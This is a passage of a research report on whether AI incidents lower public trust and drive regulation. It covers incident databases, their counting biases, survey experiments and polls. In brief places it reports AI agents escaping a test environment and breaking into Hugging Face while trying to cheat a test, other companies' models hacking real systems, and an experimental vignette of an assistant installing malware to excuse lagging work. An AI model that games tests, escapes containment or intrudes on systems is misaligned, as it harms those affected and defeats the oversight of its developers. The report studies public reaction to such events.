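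Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs never made clear whether people realize the cost before or after the government acts. If voters balk at the cost while a bill on AI agents is still in committee, the bill may die there. If they balk after it has passed, an agency with staff and a budget will already exist, and it could restrict agents years later, when few people remember the incident. That would also reduce use, contrary to even the weak version. In eleven of the twelve policy areas for which Peters and Hogwood had polling data, reorganization peaked in the same decade as public concern or in the next one, but decades are too coarse to show whether the government usually acts before the public loses interest.

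## What incident databases can and cannot show

Both views predict what happens after an incident, and the Hugging Face break-in is only one case. To test the views on many cases, researchers need a dated list of incidents. Several groups publish such lists, but they take most entries from the news, so incidents that nobody reported are missing.

### How the main collections work

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and its editors decide whether to add it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. In a near harm, something outside the system prevents the damage, for example when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned someone's voice.

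The editors ask whether a source describes a specific event, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The harm can be as small as a wrongly suspended account. They normally leave out service outages, flaws that researchers have only demonstrated, and errors confined to testing. They record allegations without judging whether they are true. They add new articles or lawsuits about a recorded event to its existing entry.

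A few people supply most of the material. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, by mid-2026. In late September 2026, the highest entry number on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was 1,697, which may slightly overstate the total because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. Two years earlier, the database held just over 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

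The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software instead of editors to identify and classify events. It counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It also lists hazards, the OECD's term for potential harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither, and another model checks for duplicates among the existing entries. The monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days, so it is likely to count a later article as a separate event.

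The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards at the end of September 2026 and about 18,935 on November 12. It added roughly as many entries in those six weeks as the AIID added in two years.

One reason is that the monitor covers a wide range of news. Entries from two days in November cover Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs, a forecast of job losses in Germany, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center parts. An entry dated November 10 and labeled an incident describes Australia's decision to create an AI regulator after the June break-in at its Medicare portal. Anyone using this list to study whether incidents lead to regulation would count that regulatory decision as an incident.

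The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its entries from the AIID, so it has the same definition of an incident, the same sources and the same treatment of duplicates. A trend that appears in both is therefore only one piece of evidence. A language model rates each entry for 13 types of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

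*AI Hacking Incidents*, a smaller list, covers cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of it. It had logged 289 by November 17, 2026. The compilers rate the evidence as confirmed in 146 cases. They date 27 attacks to 2024, 80 to 2025 and 177 to 2026 so far, but warn that these figures "show what got noticed and written up". They found two or more independent publishers for only 57 of the attacks.

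Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what an AI incident is. The totals in different incident databases therefore do not measure the same thing.

### Why a rising count can mislead

The AIID's editors logged 101 incidents from August to October 2025, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), and 148 from May to July 2026, according to a later edition (Atherton, 2026). AI systems may have caused more harm in the second period. Reporters may also have written about more of it, or contributors may have had more time to send in articles. Four quantities determine the count:

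recorded incidents = actual incidents × chance of detection × chance of coverage × chance of entry

Before an incident enters a database, someone must notice the harm and realize that an AI system was involved, a journalist must report it, and a contributor or a program must pick up the article. The chance of passing each step applies only to incidents that passed the previous one.

Suppose 1,000 AI security incidents happen in each of two years. In the second year, after a famous break-in, companies search their logs more carefully and editors are more interested in the subject.

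| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of detection | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of coverage, if detected | 10% | 16% |
| Chance of entry, if covered | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 |

Suppose 1,000 AI security incidents happen each year, and a famous break-in raises the share recorded in a database from 2% to 4%. The database would list 20 incidents in the first year and 40 in the second, even though the actual number hadn't changed. If the actual number had fallen to 600 in the second year, the recorded number would still have risen, to 24. If trust in AI also fell, the break-in could have caused both the drop in trust and the rise in recorded incidents.

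The gap between events and database entries may be far wider than in this example. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites a September 26 Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, at OpenAI and elsewhere. Most caused no known real-world harm, so the AIID's editors would probably reject them. But outsiders could not have counted them until the companies, which were the first to know, looked for them and told someone.

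An incident's chance of being recorded also depends on its type. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply to an American user to get into a database easily. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. The model may do more damage, but no single victim can afford to pursue the case and no journalist reports it.

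Public attention sometimes creates the incident. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted two long images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's cropping algorithm kept McConnell's face both times. Other users repeated the test, including with characters from *The Simpsons*, and Twitter stopped using the algorithm. Shaffer Shane (2023) argues in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* that people create such incidents by finding a demonstration that others can copy and share. The algorithm was already cropping photos before the test, but there would have been no incident to record without the posts.

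Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, found that the monthly count in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) grew from about 20 in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023. Extending that trend, they projected more than 2,500 a month by 2030 in their worst case. Because the count comes from news articles, this is partly a forecast of news coverage. The OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, which suggests that some of the growth came from there being more AI news. The falling share doesn't show that AI has become safer, because more articles about AI companies' stock prices would also lower it.

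### Borrowing from public health

Epidemiologists face a similar problem, because they see only the cases that someone tests and reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts epidemiological methods to AI. It places each type of incident in one of six phases instead of estimating an exact number of incidents. A type may have no recorded cases yet, occur rarely, or be spreading fast without effective controls. It may also have become common and uncontrolled ("endemic and unmitigated"), common but contained, or rare because the controls work.

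To find the phase, they first estimate when the reported events happened, because reports arrive late. They then divide the number of incidents by a measure of how much people use the technology. Where public attention could distort the count, they also adjust for Google searches on the subject, so that a widely shared minor case is not mistaken for a surge in incidents.

The AIID's record of self-driving incidents can be checked against better data, because California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision and the miles driven. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AIID recorded at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions to the state. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they moved exactly together. Abraham and colleagues also worked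 out the phases separately from each series, and the results matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) do not try to list every minor collision, and their cases included crashes of Teslas that a human was supposed to be supervising, so some mismatch with collision counts was likely. But anyone relying on news reports would have had almost no idea when collisions were becoming more frequent.

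Adjusting for mileage also changed the apparent trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of recorded incidents was flat, but incidents per million miles appeared to decline. Abraham and colleagues infer that the count stayed flat because driving increased. However, the estimated decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the rate per mile may not have changed.

After fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, the AI Incident Database (AIID) record entered the rapid expansion phase, then returned to its usual level within six to twelve months. That resembles the fading interest Downs described. But Uber stopped all its self-driving operations after the 2018 death, so there may also have been fewer crashes to report.

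Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics cannot determine the phase without help from people who know the industry. To show what experts could add, they read the AIID's reports themselves and identified when Waymo and Cruise changed the scale of their testing in California. They already knew the history and the state's figures, so an independent panel would have been a harder test.

Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people. The raw count jumped in 2023, but after the adjustments the increase began in March 2022 and lasted for the remaining 43 months of data. There is no official count to check this against. They measured use by the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that people had given to eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub, which would miss people who make deepfakes with phone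 apps. The six-phase rules classed the latest period as common but contained. They changed the label to uncontrolled because nobody had shown that any countermeasure reduced the underlying risk.

The label matters because journalists repeat it. In early 2026, an AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian ran a headline saying that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

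### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler calculation. For each of two periods, a researcher estimates how many times a particular harm happened and how many opportunities there were for it. They call the trend "escalating" if both the opportunities and the harm per opportunity grow, "mitigating" if opportunities grow but the harm per opportunity falls, "concentrating" if opportunities fall but the harm per opportunity grows, and "receding" if neither grows.

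One study searched the OECD monitor for cases in which Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. The search returned eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Once duplicates and general articles were removed, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Almost all of the apparent tenfold increase came from repeated and general coverage.

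OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had also reported how often its models responded badly in such conversations. To get a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues combined these figures with data on chatbot use. By their estimate, such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of these conversations that went badly therefore fell from 60% to about a third.

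These numbers are uncertain. They assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and they rely on OpenAI's measurements of bad responses in conversations it considered challenging, where models probably do worse than usual. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their estimates, "mitigating" had a probability of about 59% and "escalating" about 10%, with the remaining probability on an unclear trend. Still, someone who saw only the growing number of cases would conclude that each conversation had become more dangerous, which is the less likely interpretation.

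The method did not work for cyberattacks or deepfake scams because nobody knows how often attackers try. Attackers don't announce their attempts, and the failed ones go unreported. So for many AI security incidents, there is still no reliable way to tell a rising rate of harm from rising use or coverage.

### Who responds after an incident

News reports are a better source on what people said and did in public after an incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the 962 incidents that the AIID held in March 2025 in *From Incidents to Insights*. Since 2023, the database's editors had tagged 163 official responses from developers and deployers of AI systems to 48 incidents.

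Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and found that only five were official responses that a company had volunteered. One was a Microsoft executive's blog post about the chatbot Tay, which had begun posting racist messages within a day of its launch. In all five, the companies promised to improve but did not say what they had learned or would do differently. The other reports mostly contained comments that journalists or regulators had asked for, or reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators.

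Having a company to blame did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which the same organization had built and deployed the system made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which both developer and deployer were unknown made up 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes.

In one such case, fake nude images of girls circulated among students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Parents organized meetings, the police investigated, and state officials promised new laws. A bill against such images already existed, as Kingdon's account would predict, and two members of Congress reintroduced it. Richards and colleagues think people demanded legislation because the victims had nobody to hold responsible. If so, the pressure for new laws might be weaker after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, where an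 identified company can be investigated or sued.

That inference is tentative because it rests on only 48 incidents. The editors tagged the responses they happened to find, and there are more to find in controversial cases. The data also end before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI began publishing a list of its agents' misbehavior. Proactive disclosure may now be more common among the leading developers than five responses in 163 suggest.

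### Using the records to study trust, adoption and law

The databases can help researchers choose cases and find the original reports. Researchers need to be careful with the dates, because the AIID's editors date an incident by when it happened, if they can, rather than when the public heard of it. In September 2026, for example, they used a 2022 news report to add the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had tracked his estranged wife with a license-plate reader system.

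The public learned of many cases on OpenAI's list only months after they happened. This delay can be useful because a fall in trust that began before a disclosure could not have been a reaction to it.

Measuring how much attention an incident received requires a broader news archive than the AIID. The database holds between one and 58 reports per incident, but Richards and colleagues warn against treating the number of reports as a measure of coverage. One frequent contributor described stopping the search when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The OECD monitor is better for showing which subjects the press is covering. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others decline or come and go. Bias in the news matters much less there because the paper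 measures news coverage itself.

None of the databases records whether people trusted or used AI less after an incident. To study adoption, researchers would need weekly usage totals for the product involved and its rivals, to distinguish customers who switched to a rival from those who stopped using such products. These totals would also show how many opportunities for harm there were. To study regulation, researchers would need a record of bills that includes drafts written before the incident and covers states where no bill followed.

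The cleanest way to measure the effect of publicity would be to compare publicized break-ins with similar ones that stayed secret, but a database built from news reports contains only publicized incidents. AI companies have records of the secret ones, and the laws in California and New York that require them to report serious incidents to officials do not require those reports to be public.

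## Does learning of an AI failure lower trust? Evidence from experiments

Researchers can choose who reads about an AI failure, even though they can't compare publicized break-ins with secret ones. In a survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns participants to read either about a failure or, in the control group, about something else. Both groups then answer the same questions about trust. Because the assignment is random, the groups should start out much alike in age, politics and worry about AI. If the group that read about the failure reports less trust than the control group, and the difference is too large to be luck, researchers can conclude that the text caused it.

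Polls taken before and after an AI failure can't establish whether learning of it lowers trust. In an American survey reported by Fortune (2018), the share of millennial drivers who were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 49% to 64% after several accidents, but other things also changed in those months.

How to interpret an experiment's result depends on what the control group reads. One group might read an article about a chatbot that leaks customers' files. If the control group reads a recipe, the difference in trust between the groups includes the effect of being reminded of AI. If it reads a neutral article about chatbots, the difference comes from the leak. If it reads about an employee who leaked the same files, the experiment shows whether people react differently to AI failures and human ones, but not how much either failure lowered trust.

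### From one algorithm to another

The largest set of experiments compared AI with a human. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total. They recorded their plans before collecting data, so they could not choose the most flattering analysis afterward.

In one study, 205 people read an article, based on a real news story, about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had allotted her 56 hours of home care a week, then cut this to 32 without explanation. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, and the other half read the same article with "a person" in place of "an algorithm". Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely an algorithm (or a person) working for the state of Kentucky was to also get disability benefits wrong.

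People who had read about the algorithm expected more errors from the next algorithm than the others expected from the next person. Longoni and colleagues call this "algorithmic transference", and they found it with other articles too:

| Failure in the article | Participants | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care in Arkansas | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
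| Welfare payments in Britain | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False fraud accusations in Michigan | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits in Michigan | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |

Researchers compare gaps like these by dividing them by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. The result was about 0.35 for the first three articles and 0.55 for the last. At 0.35, if you picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the algorithm version would expect more errors about 60% of the time. That effect is modest, but it was no smaller among the 202 participants in the fraud study, who all worked or had trained in technology. In the welfare study, the effect carried over from a British benefits system to one in Arkansas.

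Longoni and colleagues think people generalize because they see algorithms as more alike than people are. In the study with 502 participants, people rated the similarity of algorithms doing this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, and that of people doing it at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. Knowledge about AI, measured with a 16-question test, made no difference. But participants rated similarity after predicting the errors, so some may have been justifying their predictions.

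A further study gives better evidence because it varied how similar the algorithms seemed. Some of its 403 participants read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. The gap between algorithm and person was 0.89 points without this note and 0.19 with it, which is small enough to be chance. If participants had simply disliked algorithms, the note should not have mattered. However, telling people that the algorithms were too different to group together comes close to telling them how to answer.

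The gap also disappeared when a human would make the final decision with help from the second algorithm. People may have reasoned that a second check catches mistakes, which would lower their estimate no matter how similar they thought algorithms were. In another study, only participants who were fairly uncomfortable with new technology showed a clear gap.

Among 201 parents and expectant parents, those who read about an algorithm's errors were more reluctant to apply for family benefits that another algorithm would calculate (3.97 on a 7-point scale, against 2.93 for the human version). The gap was half as large in a nationally representative sample asked about disability benefits. The biggest gap was in trust. After reading about errors in a county's child-abuse monitoring, participants rated their trust in a Rhode Island police department at 2.52 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it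 used a person.

None of these studies had a group that read about a working algorithm, so it is unclear how much of that 1.5-point difference came from the failure. Many people might object to a police algorithm watching for child abuse even if it had a perfect record. Earlier experiments that Longoni and colleagues review give some evidence that failures matter. People had no preference between a human and an algorithmic adviser when they didn't know either's record, but after seeing mistakes they abandoned the algorithm more readily than the human.

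The wording of a story can also affect who loses trust. In one study, 299 people read about the same kind of benefits error by an algorithm, a person or a brand. They expected more errors from another algorithm (5.14) than from another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). A headline that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face may therefore reduce trust in other AI systems more than one that OpenAI failed to secure a test, although both describe the same event.

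The company may even benefit from the first headline. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people thought less badly of a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. That protection probably has limits, because people put more blame on companies that overstated what their AI could do, according to the abstract of a 2025 Harvard Business Review article.

### A chatbot that installs malicious software

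Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested a scenario closer to a security incident. Participants read about a workplace assistant that deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its coworkers' work suffers and many of them get scolded. Some participants read that the assistant was a chatbot and others that it was human. Control groups read about the same assistant downloading ordinary software by the normal procedure, so that comparing the groups would show the effect of the bad act itself.

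The main outcome was a moral judgment rather than trust. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and assistants of its kind in general, were to do things such as break the law after someone in authority had told them not to. In the first experiment, with about 720 participants, the malicious download raised the rating for the chatbot from 2.63 to 4.53. The rating for chatbot assistants in general rose about 60% as much, from 2.74 to 3.93, even though the other chatbots had done nothing.

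But people generalized about humans too. The rating for human assistants in general rose from 2.67 to 3.49, which was not significantly different from the increase for AI assistants. This conflicts with algorithmic transference. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see human personal assistants as alike, as they do algorithms, because the group is narrow.

To set the assistant apart from its group, the second experiment, with 684 participants, used a named assistant, Ezal, and questions about all AIs and all humans instead of assistants. The AI version of Ezal still damaged the reputation of its group, with the rating for AIs in general rising from 2.51 to 3.61. With the human version, the rating for humans in general showed no real change, at 4.05 in the control group and 4.15 after the malicious download.

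Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and it is one in that a single bad act changed participants' opinion of AIs but not of humans. Yet even after reading about the malicious AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. Participants had known other humans all their lives but had much less experience of AI, so a single case could reasonably affect their opinion of AIs more.

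In the second experiment, Manoli and colleagues gave the assistant a name, widened the group and asked every participant about both humans and AIs. Because they made these changes together, the experiment can't show which one protected humanity's reputation. They also excluded about 18% of recruits in each experiment for failing a question on whether the assistant was human or AI. People who skim the news make similar mistakes, so the effect on the general public could be weaker.

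### Why the control group should read about AI

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, tested responses to news of AI advances rather than failures. In March and April 2024, they randomly assigned 1,491 American adults to read three short excerpts about either AI or other science. The AI excerpts covered the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a program that detects cervical cancer in images, and romantic relationships with chatbots such as Replika. The other excerpts covered how babies learn language from rhythm, an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love. After each excerpt, participants rated their trust in the advance on a five-point scale.

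They trusted the AI advances less in all three areas, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in relationships. The gap in relationships is more than three times the one that Longoni and colleagues found with the story of Tammy Dobbs, even though no chatbot in the excerpt had failed anyone. A large gap in trust can therefore appear without any failure, but the comparison doesn't show that good news about AI does more harm than bad news, because the two studies asked different questions.

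Nikolova and Angrisani's experiment doesn't quite show that reading about AI "decreases trust", as they write, because each group rated only the advance it had just read about, and nobody rated AI in general. A participant who had always found romance with a chatbot distasteful would give it a low rating without having lost any trust by reading about it. The excerpts also differed in more than whether they involved AI, since falling for a chatbot means relying on a product, while readers don't have to do anything with a finding about brain chemistry.

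Their questions about emotions are still useful for planning studies of incidents. Participants' fear, excitement, understanding and sense of the benefit to society accounted for almost half of the trust gap in language, and fear contributed the most. So an ordinary article about GPT-4 may frighten some readers. In Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, Nikolova and Angrisani warn that low trust could create pressure for hasty regulation, although they didn't ask participants about regulation.

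An experimenter who compares people who read about an AI break-in with people who read nothing could mistake a reaction to AI itself for an effect of the break-in. For example, average trust might be 3.4 out of 5 among people who read nothing, 3.2 among people who read a neutral article about a new OpenAI model, and 2.9 among people who read about OpenAI's agents breaking into a website. Comparing the last group with people who read nothing would put the effect of the break-in at 0.5 points, but the better estimate is the 0.3-point difference from those who read the neutral article.

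*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes an experiment closer to this design, because the control group also saw AI-generated text. Participants who were warned beforehand trusted AI-generated information less than those who saw the misinformation without a warning, but the warning explained only about 1% of the variation in trust. Adding a correction raised this to about 4%. Among people who are already thinking about AI, a warning that it can be wrong may not lower trust much.

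### When people see the errors themselves

Users also discover failures on their own, and some experiments reproduce this. In one experiment from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people worked with several algorithms on tasks such as forecasting. When one algorithm performed badly, they became less willing to use unrelated ones. This "one bad apple" effect is some evidence that spillover also happens outside written scenarios.

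People can be more selective in their distrust when they see which answers are wrong. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on whether an AI's answers were correct. Five answers with badly misjudged confidence were enough to make them more cautious on later questions. When the AI was confidently wrong in only one subject, such as math, participants distinguished between that subject and trivia instead of distrusting all its answers equally. Newspaper readers rarely get this kind of feedback. They can't tell from an article about a break-in whether their own assistant is reliable for the tasks they give it.

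Distrust doesn't necessarily help people catch an AI's errors. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, telling people to stay skeptical and check every piece of advice improved their joint performance with the AI in only one of four experiments.

People describe their own reactions as milder than these results might suggest. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how their trust had changed after they encountered hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. About 49% said it had not changed, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. People may misremember how much they trusted a chatbot a year ago, but their answers suggest that reactions vary widely, which an average can hide. A half-point fall in average trust could mean that everyone lost a little or that a third of people lost a lot, and only those who lost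 a lot are likely to stop using AI.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

If a failure lowers trust, the company or the AI system may be able to win some of it back. Most experiments on this involve a chatbot or robot that fails the person using it and then responds. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviewed earlier research and found that an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective responses. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) also broadly preferred chatbot apologies that explained the mistake to routine or sympathetic ones. But every participant got an apology, so the study can't show that apologizing works better than saying nothing. A review cited in *When Robots Say No* (2025) found mixed results for robots' apologies, denials, promises and explanations.

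One experiment measured use as well as trust. According to TU Dortmund, 261 participants talked to AI agents that had a simulated failure. Some agents then responded in a human-like way, while others explained how the system had reached its result. Both approaches restored stated trust to a similar degree, but participants who got the explanation were significantly more likely to keep using the agent.

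The evidence is mixed on whether an AI system should accept the blame for a failure. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, found with 512 participants that trust recovered more when an AI doctor attributed its failure to itself than when it blamed outside causes. *When Robots Say No* reports the opposite for a navigation task, where the best explanation for a robot's failure was an external one. Perhaps patients hear blame-shifting as an excuse, while people following a robot only want to know whether it will fail again.

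The kind of failure also matters. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity. Explaining what went wrong and showing that it has been fixed is less likely to satisfy people who think they were deceived than people who think someone made a mistake. The Hugging Face break-in could look like either kind of failure. OpenAI's test environment didn't contain the agents, which is a failure of competence. But the agents were trying to cheat, and staff let the test continue after a security alert. A technical report can explain how the agents got out, but it might not persuade anyone that the company would have stopped them.

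Trust is harder to repair after major or repeated failures. Manne (2025), in *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI*, reports University at Buffalo research in which people forgave small mistakes by an AI system that researchers had presented as competent, but no positive framing restored trust after a big one. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effectiveness as failures accumulate. In an experiment described in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than if it had not responded to the first failure.

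If people judge companies in the same way, each of OpenAI's disclosures in September and October 2026 would have made its next apology less convincing. However, most of the cases on its list predated the break-in, so not all of them were broken promises. Readers who saw only a new headline each week could easily have missed this.

### No close test of a real AI break-in

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned people to read about a real AI security incident or neutral AI news and then measured their trust. The closest match is Manoli and colleagues' experiment with a malicious chatbot they invented, but they asked mainly about morality. The trust-repair experiments don't fill the gap, because in them an AI system addresses someone it has just failed, whereas after the Hugging Face break-in a company was addressing millions of people whom the incident had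 not harmed.

A closer test could use the news of the incident itself, which came out in two stages. One group would read Hugging Face's first account, which named no culprit, and a second would read OpenAI's admission from five days later. A third group would read about a similar break-in by human hackers, and a fourth about an ordinary OpenAI product launch. Everyone would rate their trust in OpenAI, in a rival such as Anthropic and in AI generally. The researchers would repeat the questions a month later and, with permission, record how much participants used AI in between.

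Even this experiment would probably understate the effect, because many participants would already know about the break-in. If a real incident lowers trust by 0.5 points, but 60% of each group has already reacted to it, the article can lower trust only among the remaining 40%, and the measured difference would be 0.2 points. Researchers could use a lesser-known case from OpenAI's list instead, though some of those are obscure because they are less alarming.

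Other features of survey experiments exaggerate the effect. Participants have to read the article, while at home they might scroll past it. They also answer minutes later, when the story is fresh. None of the three main research projects surveyed participants again after a week or a month, so their results fit either lasting distrust or the rapid loss of interest that Downs described. Nikolova and Angrisani call for studies that follow people for longer, as do Manoli and colleagues.

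Participants also lose nothing by telling a researcher that they would hesitate to apply for disability benefits because an algorithm calculates them. Someone who couldn't pay the rent would probably apply anyway. The reluctance that Longoni and colleagues measured is therefore better evidence of how people feel about an AI system than of what they would do.

The evidence is also becoming dated. Longoni and colleagues published their results online a month before ChatGPT appeared, and their participants judged an unnamed "algorithm". In Manoli and colleagues' second experiment, only 21% of participants used AI or robotic devices at work. People who now switch between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini may see more differences between AI systems, which should reduce spillover. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems, which gave the public a good reason to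 think the systems are alike.

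## Did public opinion move after real incidents?

Unlike participants in an experiment, the public can ignore the news, and much else was happening in the summer of 2026. National polls therefore can't isolate the effect of the Hugging Face break-in, but they can show whether opinion of AI changed around that time and put a rough limit on how much.

### Which polls can be compared

A fair comparison needs one pollster asking the same question before and after the news, on known dates. Otherwise, a change of wording can look like a change of opinion. At the start of April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Of four levels of trust, 23% chose one of the top two and 64% chose one of the bottom two. Two months later, YouGov asked for a yes or a no instead, and 7% said yes while 75% said no. In late July, just after OpenAI's admission, 73% said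 no. That was two points lower than in June, before the break-in, but comparing April's 64% with July's 73% would make distrust appear to have risen by nine points.

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of Americans say AI does more harm than good, and 52% say it does equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac University reports no such middle category for a similar question, and its figure for harm is above 50%.

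Most surveys of attitudes to AI are snapshots, according to the research website Our World in Data, which lists two recurring YouGov surveys among the few that allow comparison over time. In one, workers say whether they fear automation, and in the other, Americans say whether they think robots will ever surpass human intelligence, so neither measures trust in AI companies.

Publication dates can also mislead. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center published a survey on August 10, but the interviews ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's admission. The survey that Rutgers researchers describe as showing opinion in August 2026 ran from July 5 to August 1, so some people answered it before the admission and others after.

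### Opinion before the break-in

Americans' views of AI had worsened well before July. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on March 30, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025, and 34% expected more good than harm, down from 38%. Over the same eleven months, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%.

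Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers a longer period. Pew interviewed 3,488 people from June 22 to 28, before anyone outside the companies knew of a break-in, and 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The largest shift in the series coincided with ChatGPT becoming widely known, not with a security incident.

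Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful for the months just before July, because 1,241 people answered in both February–March and June–July. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States went from 41.9% to 39.5%. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so opinion may not have moved. About half of the second-round interviews took place from July 7 onward, after hackers used Meta's chatbot to take over Instagram accounts in June. That incident doesn't seem to have made people's expectations noticeably worse.

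However, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6% between the same two rounds. So views on AI can move by about 12 points in four months, and a survey of this size can detect it. A data center may also affect people's own bills, whereas a break-in at a website for software developers costs most people nothing. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 72% of those who opposed a data center in their community said electricity costs were part of the reason.

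The best baseline for September is the 55% who expected harm in Quinnipiac's March poll, because Annenberg's flat spring figures suggest that the rise had stopped before the break-in. If the share had kept rising by a point a month, as it did in Quinnipiac's polls up to March, it would have reached about 61% by September.

### Before and after July 21

Two pairs of polls allow a comparison of opinion before and after OpenAI's admission. YouGov interviewed 1,604 adult citizens for The Economist from May 29 to June 1, and YouGov (2026) interviewed another 1,559 from July 25 to 27, starting four days after the admission. The Quinnipiac University Poll conducted its earlier interviews from March 19 to 23 and released its later poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on September 30. If it again released the results a week after interviews ended, people answered about two months after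 the admission.

| Answer | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 65% | 63% | −2 |
| Do not trust AI to make ethical decisions (YouGov) | 75% | 73% | −2 |
| Trust AI to make ethical decisions (YouGov) | 7% | 11% | +4 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% | 53% | −2 |
| AI will do more good than harm in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 34% | 34% | 0 |

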